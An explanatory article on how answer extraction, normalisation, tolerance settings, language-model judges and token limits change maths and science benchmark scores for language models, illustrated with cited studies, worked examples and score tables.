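# How answer normalisation, language-model judges and time limits affect maths and science benchmark scores

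## From a model's response to a benchmark score

A final-answer benchmark is a set of problems, each stored with a short reference answer that the benchmark's authors consider correct. To test a language model, an evaluator sends it the problems, finds the final answer in each response, compares it with the reference answer and reports the percentage that agree. The format suits mathematics and the sciences because many of their problems end in a number, a formula or a short list. *MathArena* (2025), for example, reuses school and university competitions of 30 to 53 problems each.

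Many models that evaluators now test this way are reasoning models, which write out their working, sometimes at great length, before answering. MathArena allows each response up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the answer to grade may be a single fraction near the end. The grader is the whole procedure that marks such a response "correct" or "incorrect". It can be fixed rules, code, a language model or a mixture, and the choice of grader alone can change a score by tens of points.

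### Why the answers are open

Multiple choice would remove most of the difficulty of grading, since the grader would only have to read off a letter. But a model can often pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to answer from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On the two-option TruthfulQA v2 it reached 83%. Something in the wording of the correct option evidently gives it away. When the researchers removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy dropped by over 20% across models, and several models changed rank.

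Many multiple-choice questions are too vague to use without their options, and Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions when they kept only those that were specific enough and had a unique answer. Open answers are also harder to grade, which is the larger problem. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct responses to a question $Q$. Multiple choice reduces this set to one option, but with open answers it can be infinite, since even a plain fraction has infinitely many equivalent expressions. The grader has to decide whether an open answer $R$ belongs to $A_Q$, and it usually has only one member of the set, the reference answer $a$. It therefore checks something narrower, whether $R$ and $a$ mean the same thing.

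### One answer through every step

Suppose a mechanics problem asks how far a trolley rolls before it stops. The reference answer is "3.0 m", and a model's response ends with "about 300 cm". The response is correct, but there are at least seven places in the scoring process where it can lose the point.

The first is the answer instruction, the sentence in the prompt about where and in what form to give the result. A common choice is the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which draws a box around a formula. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) allows either a box or a line starting with "Answer:". In *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of medical physics calculations, Nusrat (2026) asks for a value and a unit inside the box. If the trolley prompt has no such sentence, the model may not use a box or metres, which makes every later step harder.

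A model's response may stop too early. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) capped responses at 4,096 tokens and found that between 2.8% and 6.8% of them, depending on the model, broke off before the working was complete. A trolley response that ends halfway through the energy balance has no final answer, even if the model was close to reaching 300 cm.

Extraction means finding the final answer in the response. Nusrat's grader looks for the last boxed expression, then an answer line, then the last equation, then the last number, and takes the first of these it finds. With this order, it could miss an unboxed "about 300 cm" and take an equation from the working instead, such as the one for the trolley's deceleration. A stricter rule that searches only for "Answer:" would find nothing. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) keeps separate counts of wrong answers,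 extraction failures and "hard failures", where the request to the model crashed or timed out, though all three lower accuracy equally. Separate counts are useful because missing answers can account for many of the lost points. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, five models lost 231 answer points over 11,250 responses, 71 of them on responses with no readable final answer.

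Normalisation rewrites the extracted answer in a standard form without changing its value. Here it should drop "about" and turn 300 cm into 3 m. A crude normaliser deletes the unit and passes on 300, which is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Physics benchmarks often have to match answers given in different units. *UGPhysics* (2025) gives the pair "0.055 s" and "55 ms", and *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) gives $0.6\times10^{-6}$ m and 600 nm. Nusrat's grader converts units with a software library but treats the gray and the sievert as different units. Both reduce to joules per kilogram but measure different quantities, so a conversion based only on dimensions would accept a wrong answer.

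The equivalence check decides whether the extracted answer and the reference mean the same. Compared as text, "3" and "3.0" differ. Compared as numbers they agree, and most graders also allow some slack: an answer $x$ passes against a reference $g$ if

$$|x-g| \le b\,|g|,$$

where $b$ is the tolerance. Nusrat sets $b$ between 0.5% and 2% according to the type of calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses 5%. For the trolley, 5% admits anything from 2.85 m to 3.15 m, so a model that made a slip and got 2.9 m would pass; at 1% it would fail. Formulas need computer algebra instead. MathArena converts LaTeX into expressions for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and tests those for equality. Without such a step even $-\sqrt2+1$ fails against $1-\sqrt2$, a case that *Improving Mathematical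 Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. A grader built only from text patterns and computer algebra is a rule-based grader.

Some benchmarks ask for code, which the grader has to run. The model's final answer is then an answer function, a short program that the grader runs to obtain or test a value. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, accepts Python functions as well as formulas and numbers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has CritPt's official server grade the answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If the trolley problem asked for a function of the starting speed, a correct function could still be slow enough to hit a timeout, which is when a computation is stopped for exceeding its time limit. These limits often count wall-clock time, which includes waiting caused by other jobs on the machine, so the same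 function can pass on a quiet server and fail on a busy one.

The last step is averaging. Models usually give varying responses to the same prompt, so evaluators run each problem several times. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report both mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. The two can differ widely. On their corrected version of one physics benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a mean@4 of 78.7% and a pass@4 of 91.4%. Artificial Analysis mostly reports pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, pooled over all repeats. If a model solves the trolley problem correctly four times, answering three times in metres and once in centimetres, a grader that ignores units gives it 0.75, and the missing quarter looks like unreliability in the model.

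### Where a language model can enter

Fixed rules struggle with free text, so many graders hand part of the work to a language model, in one of three places.

A language model can also extract the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a small model to extract a concise answer from every response, on the grounds that reasoning models often ignore the requested format. Jo and colleagues instead feed the tested model its own working, followed by "Answer:", and take what it writes next. In the trolley example, this second pass might produce either "300 cm" or "3 m", which are equally valid.

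A language model used as a normaliser rewrites the answer in the form that later rules require. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, one model both extracts the answer and reformats it. In a check of 100 cases, its extraction accuracy was 98 to 99%. In the one clear extraction failure, the tested model revised its answer partway through and the extractor missed the change. The check also found a malformed formula that the extractor had copied without repairing. *LogicSkills* counts this as a normalisation failure, which is debatable because a normaliser that repairs formulas is doing some of the tested model's work.

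The third role is the LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. UGPhysics uses one only on answers its rules have rejected, so the judge can correct a wrong rejection, such as that of "55 ms", but not a wrong acceptance. MathArena runs a judge alongside its parser, and a person inspects every case where the two disagree. The term can cause confusion because Chandak and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-judge" for a model that assesses a response without seeing the reference, which is much harder. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek v3's agreement with correct gradings, measured by Scott's π (where 1 is perfect), was 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it.

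These roles often merge. The judge prompt in *Physics* (2025) has the model extract the answer and grade it in a single call. It tells the model to accept unit conversions but reject an answer with no unit unless the question specifies one, so "300 cm" passes and a bare "300" does not. Using a single call is convenient, but it makes it harder to tell which step caused an error unless the evaluator stores the extracted answer as well as the verdict. Storing the full responses matters even more, because it allows rescoring, which means applying a different grader to the same responses without running the tested model again.

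### False negatives and false positives

A grader can go wrong in two directions. A false negative is a correct answer that it marks wrong, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it marks correct. Take 100 answers, of which 80 are in fact correct:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 74 | 6 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 1 (false positive) | 19 | 20 |
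| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The published score is 75 and the true one is 80. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 74/80 or 92.5%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 19/20 or 95%. Papers on graders often give precision instead of specificity, and the two are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 74/75 or about 98.7%. It makes the grader look good whenever the tested model is good, because there are few wrong answers to accept by mistake.

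The errors also partly cancel, so seven wrong verdicts shift the score by only five points. A grader that misgraded twelve answers, six in each direction, would still report exactly 80. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the grader works.

Graders differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based graders for mathematics. Almost every answer the graders accepted was correct (precision above 99%), but they rejected about one correct answer in seven (average recall of 86%), typically because it took an unexpected form. The paper's example is "3 hours" against "180 minutes". Language models that judge without a reference answer tend to make the opposite error. Chandak and colleagues found that over 80% of the errors made by the strongest ones were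 wrong answers marked correct.

### Wrong references and ill-posed problems

The model can also lose the point on the trolley problem when every step of the grader works, because the reference answer may be wrong or the problem may not determine an answer. A better grader recovers correct answers that were wrongly rejected, but someone has to redo the physics to correct a wrong reference.

Ansari and colleagues had physicists sort rejected answers by the source of the error. Any flaw in the problem or the reference answer counted as a benchmark error, whatever the model did. If both were sound, a wrong answer was a model error, and a correct answer that the grader rejected was a grader error. Of 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol's answers had been marked wrong, 143 (57%) were benchmark errors, 95 (38%) were grader errors and 12 (5%) were model errors.

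One of the grader errors concerned the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, which equals the reference answer of $\sqrt6P/18$, but the benchmark's formula-comparison score was zero. One of the wrong reference answers was $-\sqrt2$ for a ratio of two quantities of the form $1-\cos\theta$, which cannot be negative. The correct value is $2-\sqrt2$. Another item asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or speed.

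The physicists reviewed only rejected answers, so those percentages exclude false positives. For two of the benchmarks, the audit included only questions that the model had failed on every attempt (up to five). When two reviewers labelled the same case, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third had to decide. Still, only 12 of the 250 cases were attributed to model errors, so relabelling the doubtful cases would be unlikely to make model errors the main cause.

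A wrong reference answer can reward models for repeating the error. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) took one reference value from a published paper in which the value was wrong. Twelve models that gave the correct value scored about 50% on that task, while two that gave the paper's wrong value received full marks. A more capable judge does not prevent this kind of problem and may even make it worse. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a number-theory problem whose reference lists four pairs of integers but omits others that qualify, such as (9, 2). The tested model gave the complete solution, but the stronger of two judges rejected it because the judge had been instructed to treat the reference as correct. On problems whose figure was missing, the model correctly replied 28 times that it lacked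 the information to answer, and the stronger judge marked all 28 replies wrong.

The same rounding discrepancy can count as a model error or a grader error, depending on the grading policy. EngTrace counts 38 answers within 0.2% of the target as incorrect because its questions specify the digits required. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of interactive physics scenes, regrades 35 answers from fail to pass because the formula was correct and only the rounding fell outside the tolerance. Both policies are defensible, so an error count means little unless the evaluator states what the question required.

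### When models are a few points apart

If one model scores 40 and another 80, a grader that loses five points leaves the conclusion standing. At the top of a leaderboard the gaps are much smaller. In MathArena's 2025 results the two leading models averaged 87.6% and 87.4% over four competitions. One problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points there, or 0.8 in the four-way average, so a parser that fails on one model's notation for one problem can reverse the order. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the grading models for three of its tests in August, most models moved by less than a point on its overall index, but one gained 2.7. (The update also revised a fourth test, so the new graders may not account for all of that.)

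Capable models also make fewer real mistakes for the grader to catch. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the grader from the table will reject about seven correct answers and just under five wrong ones, so most of the measured error rate comes from the grader.

A grading fault can change how models rank, because models write their answers differently and so can lose different numbers of points. Suppose model A answers 80% of problems correctly and model B 83%, but the grader accepts 98% of A's correct answers and only 92.5% of B's, because B favours unusual forms. If the grader also rejects 95% of each model's wrong answers, A scores 79.4% and B 77.6%. There is some reason to expect this bias against stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that the grading rules rejected more of their correct answers, because stronger models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.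 Changing the LLM judge can also reorder models.

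## Extracting and comparing answers by fixed rules

A rule-based grader takes little compute to run, and with the same software and settings it nearly always gives a response the same verdict. But it recognises only the forms of answer its author wrote rules for, so its accuracy depends heavily on what kind of answer the problems have.

### Whole-number answers

Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many evaluators use as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. The answers need almost no normalisation because they have no units or brackets and don't involve a choice between a fraction and a decimal. *Ask-E* (2026) relies on fixed rules for AIME for this reason, but notes that such rules under-count correct answers when the answers are expressions like $\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}$.

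*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post from May, gives an idea of how much whole-number answers help string comparison. It applies several graders to the same responses from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify, a grading library that uses computer algebra, raised scores by one to three points on AIME, where answers are whole numbers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems whose answers include fractions, roots and polynomials, the same change raised scores by 18 and 23 points.

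Even when every answer is a whole number, a grader still has to find it in the model's response. The same models scored 5% or less on AIME with a poorly chosen extraction pattern and 65 to 80% with better ones. Requiring whole numbers also limits which problems a benchmark can include. An AIME problem whose natural result is a fraction $m/n$ typically requires $m+n$ as the answer, but this conversion does not work for physics problems whose answers are formulas.

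### The answer instruction

An answer instruction works best when it asks for the format that the model would use anyway. Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, ran four Qwen3 models with three instructions: put the answer in a box, put it on a last line starting with "Answer:", or nothing at all. The "Answer:" wording came from DAPO, a training data set for mathematical reasoning. These are the MATH-500 scores, in percent:

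| Model | Box requested | No instruction | "Answer:" line requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0 | 78.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 78.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 82.3 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 80.8 | 52.8 |

Leaving out the instruction to box the answer lowered scores by about two points at most, presumably because these models box their answers by default. Asking for an "Answer:" line lowered scores by 20 to 42 points.

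The extractor changed along with the instruction, so the drop has more than one cause. The "Answer:" pattern missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of all responses from the smallest model, but in only 2.7% from the largest. Counting those responses as correct still leaves scores well below the boxed condition, and Sang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason worse. That may be right, but the "Answer:" condition also used a different comparison rule, exact string matching. AIME is better evidence for worse reasoning because its answers are whole numbers, and string matching rarely rejects those when they are correct. The 32B model's score on the 2025 AIME problems fell from 20.8% to 5.6%, though missed boxes may explain some of that drop.

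An evaluator can also start the answer for the model. One experiment in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) uses a prompt that ends in "Final answer: \boxed{", so the model only has to fill the box. This should reduce the number of missing boxes, but it also makes the model commit to an answer at a point the evaluator chose.

### Extraction patterns

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, isolated the effect of extraction by applying three rules to the same Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 grade-school word problems with numerical answers. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", the marker GSM8K itself uses, gave 87.87%. A looser rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign. It often picked up a piece of arithmetic from the working, and gave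 54.59%.

The last-number rule accepted 33 more responses than the marker rule. Some of these had continued past the marker or given a later final value, so the last-number rule recovered some correct answers that the marker rule had missed. Only hand-labelling could show how many of the rest were lucky matches. The risk of such matches is greater on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses no last-number fallback in its MATH grader, because a stray digit in the working can match the reference answer and produce a false positive. The rule also extracts the wrong value from many answers, such as 9 from $\frac{7}{9}$ and 2 from $14+7\sqrt2$.

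Many graders try several patterns in order, as Nusrat's does. The grader in *More Accurate or More Efficient?* first looks for the marker that the prompt requested. If it doesn't find one, it looks for boxed answers, numbers and concluding phrases. Each fallback recovers some correct answers but adds some risk of extracting the wrong text.

It is a mistake for a scorer not to look for the requested format first, even when its fallback rules are good. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompts asked for a line reading "The answer is" and a letter, but the scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took an option from the explanation instead. Terse responses avoided this problem. On one test, the error gave a fine-tuned model a spurious lead of 29.8 points, which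 disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first.

A box is easier to find than a phrase, but the grader has to match braces, because a pattern that stops at the first closing brace cuts `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` short. Responses with several boxes are harder to grade. If a response boxes the two roots of an equation separately, a rule that takes only the last box misses one root, and the response loses the point. A rule that takes every box will sometimes include an intermediate result. Asking the model to put all values in one box avoids this problem if it complies.

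### Cleaning up strings

The simplest way to compare an extracted answer with the reference answer is to tidy both strings and test whether they are identical. Typical rules turn `\dfrac` into `\frac` and delete dollar signs, spaces and the LaTeX commands that resize brackets. *Auditing the Judge* (November 2026) still grades MATH this way, except that it compares plain decimals by value. Under these rules, `\dfrac12` matches `\frac12` but `\frac12` does not match `0.5`, and the paper acknowledges that this may mislabel equivalent forms.

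String comparison is fast and cannot get stuck on a difficult expression. It also accepts few wrong answers if the rules change only the appearance of an answer. Rules that delete content, such as the unit in the trolley's 300 cm, are riskier. A grader that strips the percent sign will match "50%" to a reference of 50 but not to 0.5, while a grader that converts percentages to fractions does the reverse. Deleting commas is right for the number 1,234 but wrong for a list containing 1 and 234.

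*Entropy Regularization* normalises both answers under two independent conventions and accepts a match under either. Between them, the conventions remove units, degree signs, currency symbols and digit separators. Accepting either match should recover more correct answers than using a single convention, but it should also produce more accidental matches.

However, no list of string rules can cover every pair of equivalent algebraic expressions, even if it includes particular pairs such as $\sqrt8$ and $2\sqrt2$.

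### Symbolic comparison

A symbolic grader converts both answers to SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the result is zero, the answers agree:

$$(x-1)^2-(x^2-2x+1)=0 .$$

Subtraction does not work for every kind of answer, so sets, intervals and equations need their own rules. For example, the equations $2x+4y+z=19$ and $4x+8y+2z=38$ describe the same plane, but subtracting one left-hand side from the other does not give zero. The grader has to test whether one equation is a multiple of the other.

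Math-Verify has rules for many of these cases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, released it in January 2025. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, it applies its extraction patterns from the most specific to the most general and tries the last match first. An example in Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation compares $\{1,3\}\cup\{2,4\}$ with $\{1,2,3,4\}$. The comparison function takes the reference answer first and the model's answer second, and the order matters, according to a comment in the code.

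The same documentation reports scores on one benchmark of 0.0802 with an evaluator called Harness, 0.1288 with Qwen's and 0.1328 with Math-Verify, and presents the higher score as a sign of accuracy. A higher score alone doesn't show that a grader is more accurate, because a grader that accepted every answer would give the highest score.

Symbolic comparison can accept wrong answers. If a problem asks for the factorised form of $x^2-2x+1$, a model can pass by copying that expression into the answer box, because it equals $(x-1)^2$. The same can happen with problems that say "simplify" or "write as a single fraction". When a problem tests the form of the answer, the grader needs to check the form separately.

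Symbolic comparison can also mark correct answers wrong. An answer the parser cannot read usually counts as wrong, and words such as "north" are not algebra. Simplifying the difference between two expressions can fail to give zero even when they are equal. It can also run for a very long time, so *Entropy Regularization* stops it after five seconds.

### Numerical tolerance

When both answers are numbers, *Entropy Regularization* allows a difference of $10^{-6}$. If that is an absolute difference, 0.333333 matches $\frac13$ but 0.3333 does not. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, rounds to six places by default. Both settings suit pure mathematics, where an answer is usually exact and a long decimal is another way of writing it, but they are too strict for a physics problem whose reference answer has two significant figures.

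An absolute tolerance also fails for very small quantities. If the reference answer is $6\times10^{-7}$ m, the wavelength of orange light, a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ m would accept zero. A percentage tolerance like Nusrat's solves this but can accept wrong integers. At 1%, an AIME answer of 501 passes when the correct answer is 500. The tolerance should therefore depend on the type of answer, with none for counts and other integers.

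### One set of responses, three scores

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* shows how these choices combine. The study followed a disagreement of about 20 points between two graders on the same Qwen3 responses. It used eight responses to each MATH-500 problem, 4,000 per model, generated with the DAPO prompt, which specifies a last line starting with "Answer:". The models were in thinking mode, in which they write out long working and then usually box the answer, whatever format the prompt specifies.

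The simplest of the three scorers searches the last 300 characters of a response for "Answer:" and compares strings after a fixed clean-up. The second does the same but reads the boxed answer if there is no "Answer:" line. The third is Math-Verify with its default settings. All percentages in each row come from the same responses.

| Model and benchmark | "Answer:" line only | "Answer:" line or box | Math-Verify |
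|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the box fallback recovers 59.6 points from responses with a correct boxed answer but no readable "Answer:" line. Math-Verify recovers another 18.2, which the post attributes to symbolic comparison. Its examples include matching 0.5 with 1/2, $2\sqrt2$ with $\sqrt8$, and $\frac12(p-q)$ with $\frac{p-q}{2}$. Another example had failed to match only because of brackets around $\frac12$, which a better string rule could have removed. Math-Verify also changes how answers are extracted, so the 18.2 points may not all come from symbolic comparison, though the small gains on AIME suggest that most do.

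The order of the two models also changes. On MATH-500, the 14B model leads by 16.5 points when only the "Answer:" line counts, but trails by 6.4 with the box fallback and by 1.8 under Math-Verify. It leads in the first column because it followed the format instruction more often, so that column alone would make it look much better at mathematics than the smaller model.

The 96.35% figure is certainly closer to the true accuracy than 18.55%, but it may include false positives. The post does not report a hand check of the answers that Math-Verify accepted, and one of its recovered examples is $(x-1)^2$ given as $x^2-2x+1$, which would be a false positive if the problem had asked for the factored form.

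### Gains from training that depend on the grader

The team had come across all this while developing CRISP, a method that trains a model to give shorter answers by imitating its own behaviour under an instruction to be concise. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's typical MATH-500 response had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The change in accuracy depends entirely on the scorer:

| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | Before training | After training | Change |
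|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line only | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.42 |
| "Answer:" line or box | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.55 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.35 |

Training had led the model to use the requested "Answer:" line and plainer notation, such as 1/2 instead of a typeset fraction, which the string rules could read. Math-Verify missed some of these answers because, without a box or LaTeX delimiters, its default patterns recognise only numbers and arithmetic that begins with a digit. A response ending in "Answer: Evelyn" therefore scored zero even when Evelyn was correct.

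The team then added a second pass that takes the text after "Answer:", puts it in a box and runs Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses and brought the trained model to about 96.2%. The same pass adds at most 0.7 points to the untrained model's score. So training most likely changed accuracy by close to zero, and both the 66-point gain and the 3-point loss come from the grader.

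Such an error can affect a paper's main claim. In March 2026 the abstract of *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, reported that it improved MATH-500 accuracy by 9 to 16 points on the two Qwen3 models, and argued that this was because unnecessary tokens compound errors. The team's later model card, *CRISP* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses a grader that reads both answer formats. With this grader, Qwen3-8B scores 95.7% both before and after training, and the 14B model rises from 93.0% to between 95.2% and 96.3%. A third model, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 8B, still improves by 8 to 11 points, so the method may help some models.

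Each row of the table above uses the same scorer before and after training. That is necessary, but the scorer must also read both models' answer formats equally well. A paper that reports a gain from training should show how many answers the scorer failed to parse before and after training, because a drop in parsing failures can be mistaken for learning.

Low baselines are a wider problem in this literature. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed better reasoning from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They could not confirm the gains because the papers gave the models much lower scores before this training than earlier reports had. Faulty parsing could have caused the low scores, as could prompt wording or length limits.

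### The Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest correction of this kind dates from February 2025, when Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of open models that is no longer active. Its mathematics test used the 1,324 problems in the hardest level of MATH and showed each model five worked examples. Answers had to follow the examples' format, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader parsed the text in the [ANSWER] position with SymPy and compared it with the reference answer.

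Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes what went wrong and what happened when the company regraded all 3,751 models. The failures occurred at every stage:

| Stage | Answer | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's" followed by $\frac19$ | nothing found | 1/9 |
| Extraction | a boxed 5 in mid-sentence | nothing found | 5 |
| Parsing | $2x+4y+z-19=0$ | 0 | the equation |
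| Parsing | $(-\infty,-14)\cup(-3,\infty)$ | nothing | union of two intervals |
| Parsing | 100% | nothing | 1 |
| Parsing | a matrix of fractions | nothing | the matrix |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparison | $k=1$ and 1 | different | equal |
| Comparison | $\{1\}\cup\{1,4\}$ and $\{1,4\}$ | different | equal |
| Comparison | two equal matrices | different | equal |

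Extracting the equation as 0 is arguably the worst of these errors. When a grader extracts nothing, someone can at least count the missing answers. But a partial extraction looks like a normal answer, and this one would match any problem whose reference answer is 0.

Models solved 61 more problems on average under Math-Verify, a rise of 4.66 points. The gains were very uneven between models, which changed the rankings. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled theirs. Algebra gained the most of any topic, 8.27 points, probably because its answers are often sets. The top 20 in mathematics changed greatly. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but some models further down rose by 200 places or more.

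The leaderboard presented the old grader's scores as a measure of mathematics, but they measured it very inaccurately for whole families of models. The old grader's strictness is reasonable if the score is meant to include following instructions, because the prompt demonstrated the answer format five times and a model that ignored it did not do what it was asked.

### When the reference answer goes through the parser

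The grader usually parses the reference answer too, and errors there affect every model. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined five rule-based graders in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* before using one to train a reasoning model. One, from Qwen2.5, lost the exponent when it parsed a boxed $a^2$. If such a parser also reads the reference, $a^2$ and $a^3$ both become $a$, and a wrong answer passes. Another sometimes stalled. The original MATH grader and the DeepScaleR project's grader both accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify, which the team adopted.

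He and colleagues found that parsing the reference directly with Math-Verify can alter the expression, and that putting it inside `\boxed{}` first was "a crucial step". This is probably for the same reason that the CRISP model lost points. Many data sets store references as bare text, and outside LaTeX delimiters Math-Verify's default patterns match little more than numbers. The researchers accept an answer at once if its parsed text is identical to the reference, and use symbolic comparison only if it is not. They warn that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

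A simple check finds many of these errors before any model is involved. The evaluator puts each reference answer in the format that the prompt requests and submits it as if it were a model's response, and every one should pass. He et al. used a similar check when they assembled their training problems. They extracted the answer from each written solution with Math-Verify and kept only problems where it matched the stored answer.

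The software version can also matter. *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Kydlíček, 2025) lists 15 releases of Math-Verify between 21 January and 27 February 2025, and two since then. Kydlíček and colleagues saw only trivial differences between two of the early releases.

### Number formats in other languages

Extraction rules written for English can make a model look worse at mathematics in other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) studied MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. With a commonly used extractor, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

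That extractor deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and removes trailing zeros. When a French response gives two thousand as "2.000", the extractor returns 2. Replacing only the extractor raised GPT-5's French score to 90.0%. Correcting only the translation errors in the French questions gave 88.0%. Both changes together gave 98.4%, against 99.6% in English. Most of GPT-5's apparent weakness in French therefore came from the extractor and the translation errors, in roughly equal parts.

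Some models use Bengali numerals, which the new extractor converts to the digits 0 to 9. With this extractor, the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. Its score did not change in Swahili, where it writes numbers much as it does in English. DeepSeek R1's French score did not change either, so the points lost without the new extractor depend on the combination of model and language.

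Peter and colleagues stress that the new extractor is not a general solution. It takes the last number in the response, drops a final ".00" or ",00", and then deletes every remaining comma and full stop. This works because the answers are whole numbers, but on a benchmark with decimals it would turn 3.5 into 35.

### Warning signs

A high share of unparsed answers is the most obvious sign of trouble, and evaluators should count it separately for each model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a fixed pattern failed on multiple-choice tests, where it only had to find a letter. On GPQA's science questions, it failed on 1.1% of responses from Falcon-3 7B, 21.2% from Apertus 70B and 83.0% from EuroLLM 1.7B. Uneven losses like these can reverse a ranking. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scored a point higher than Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when answers were extracted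 by fixed patterns, but five points lower when humans graded them.

Answers can also go unparsed because the response reached its token limit. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens on GSM8K, 59.2% of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With the same extraction rule and a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.2% hit the limit and accuracy was 93.18%. It is therefore worth checking why each response stopped before rewriting the extractor. A low count of unparsed answers does not prove that extraction works. Verma's loose rule took the last number whenever its other patterns failed, so it would seldom have returned no answer, yet it still lost more than a third of the points.

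Another sign is a score far below the one the model's developer published. Hugging Face first noticed its problem with Qwen models this way, and such a gap led Sang and colleagues to test answer formats.

The easiest test is to change the format line in the prompt on a small sample. A shift of a point or two is normal, but a 20-point shift needs an explanation. The evaluator can look for one by rescoring the stored responses with an extractor that reads both formats. If most of the difference disappears, the grader caused it. If it remains, the evaluator should read some of the rejected responses, because the format instruction itself may be making the model worse at the problems.

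## Using a language model to put answers into a standard form

Some evaluators handle free-text responses by using a language model only to extract or rewrite the answer, and a fixed program to compare it with the reference answer. However, a language model that can follow a solution can often finish or correct it too, so it may return an answer that the tested model never gave.

### Choosing the model that rewrites the answer

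The tested model can restate its own answer in a second turn. Jo and colleagues do this with their "Answer:" prompt, and CritPt does it with a code template. Any skill used in restating the answer is then the tested model's own. However, the model gets another look at the problem, and it loses points if it is bad at the required format.

A separate language model can extract the answer from a response. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 19 small models to do this, using 26,900 labelled responses. An xFinder model receives the question, the response, and the type and range of possible answers, and returns either the answer or a "no valid answer" label. Using one extractor for every tested model makes scores easier to compare, but the extractor's own knowledge can affect them.

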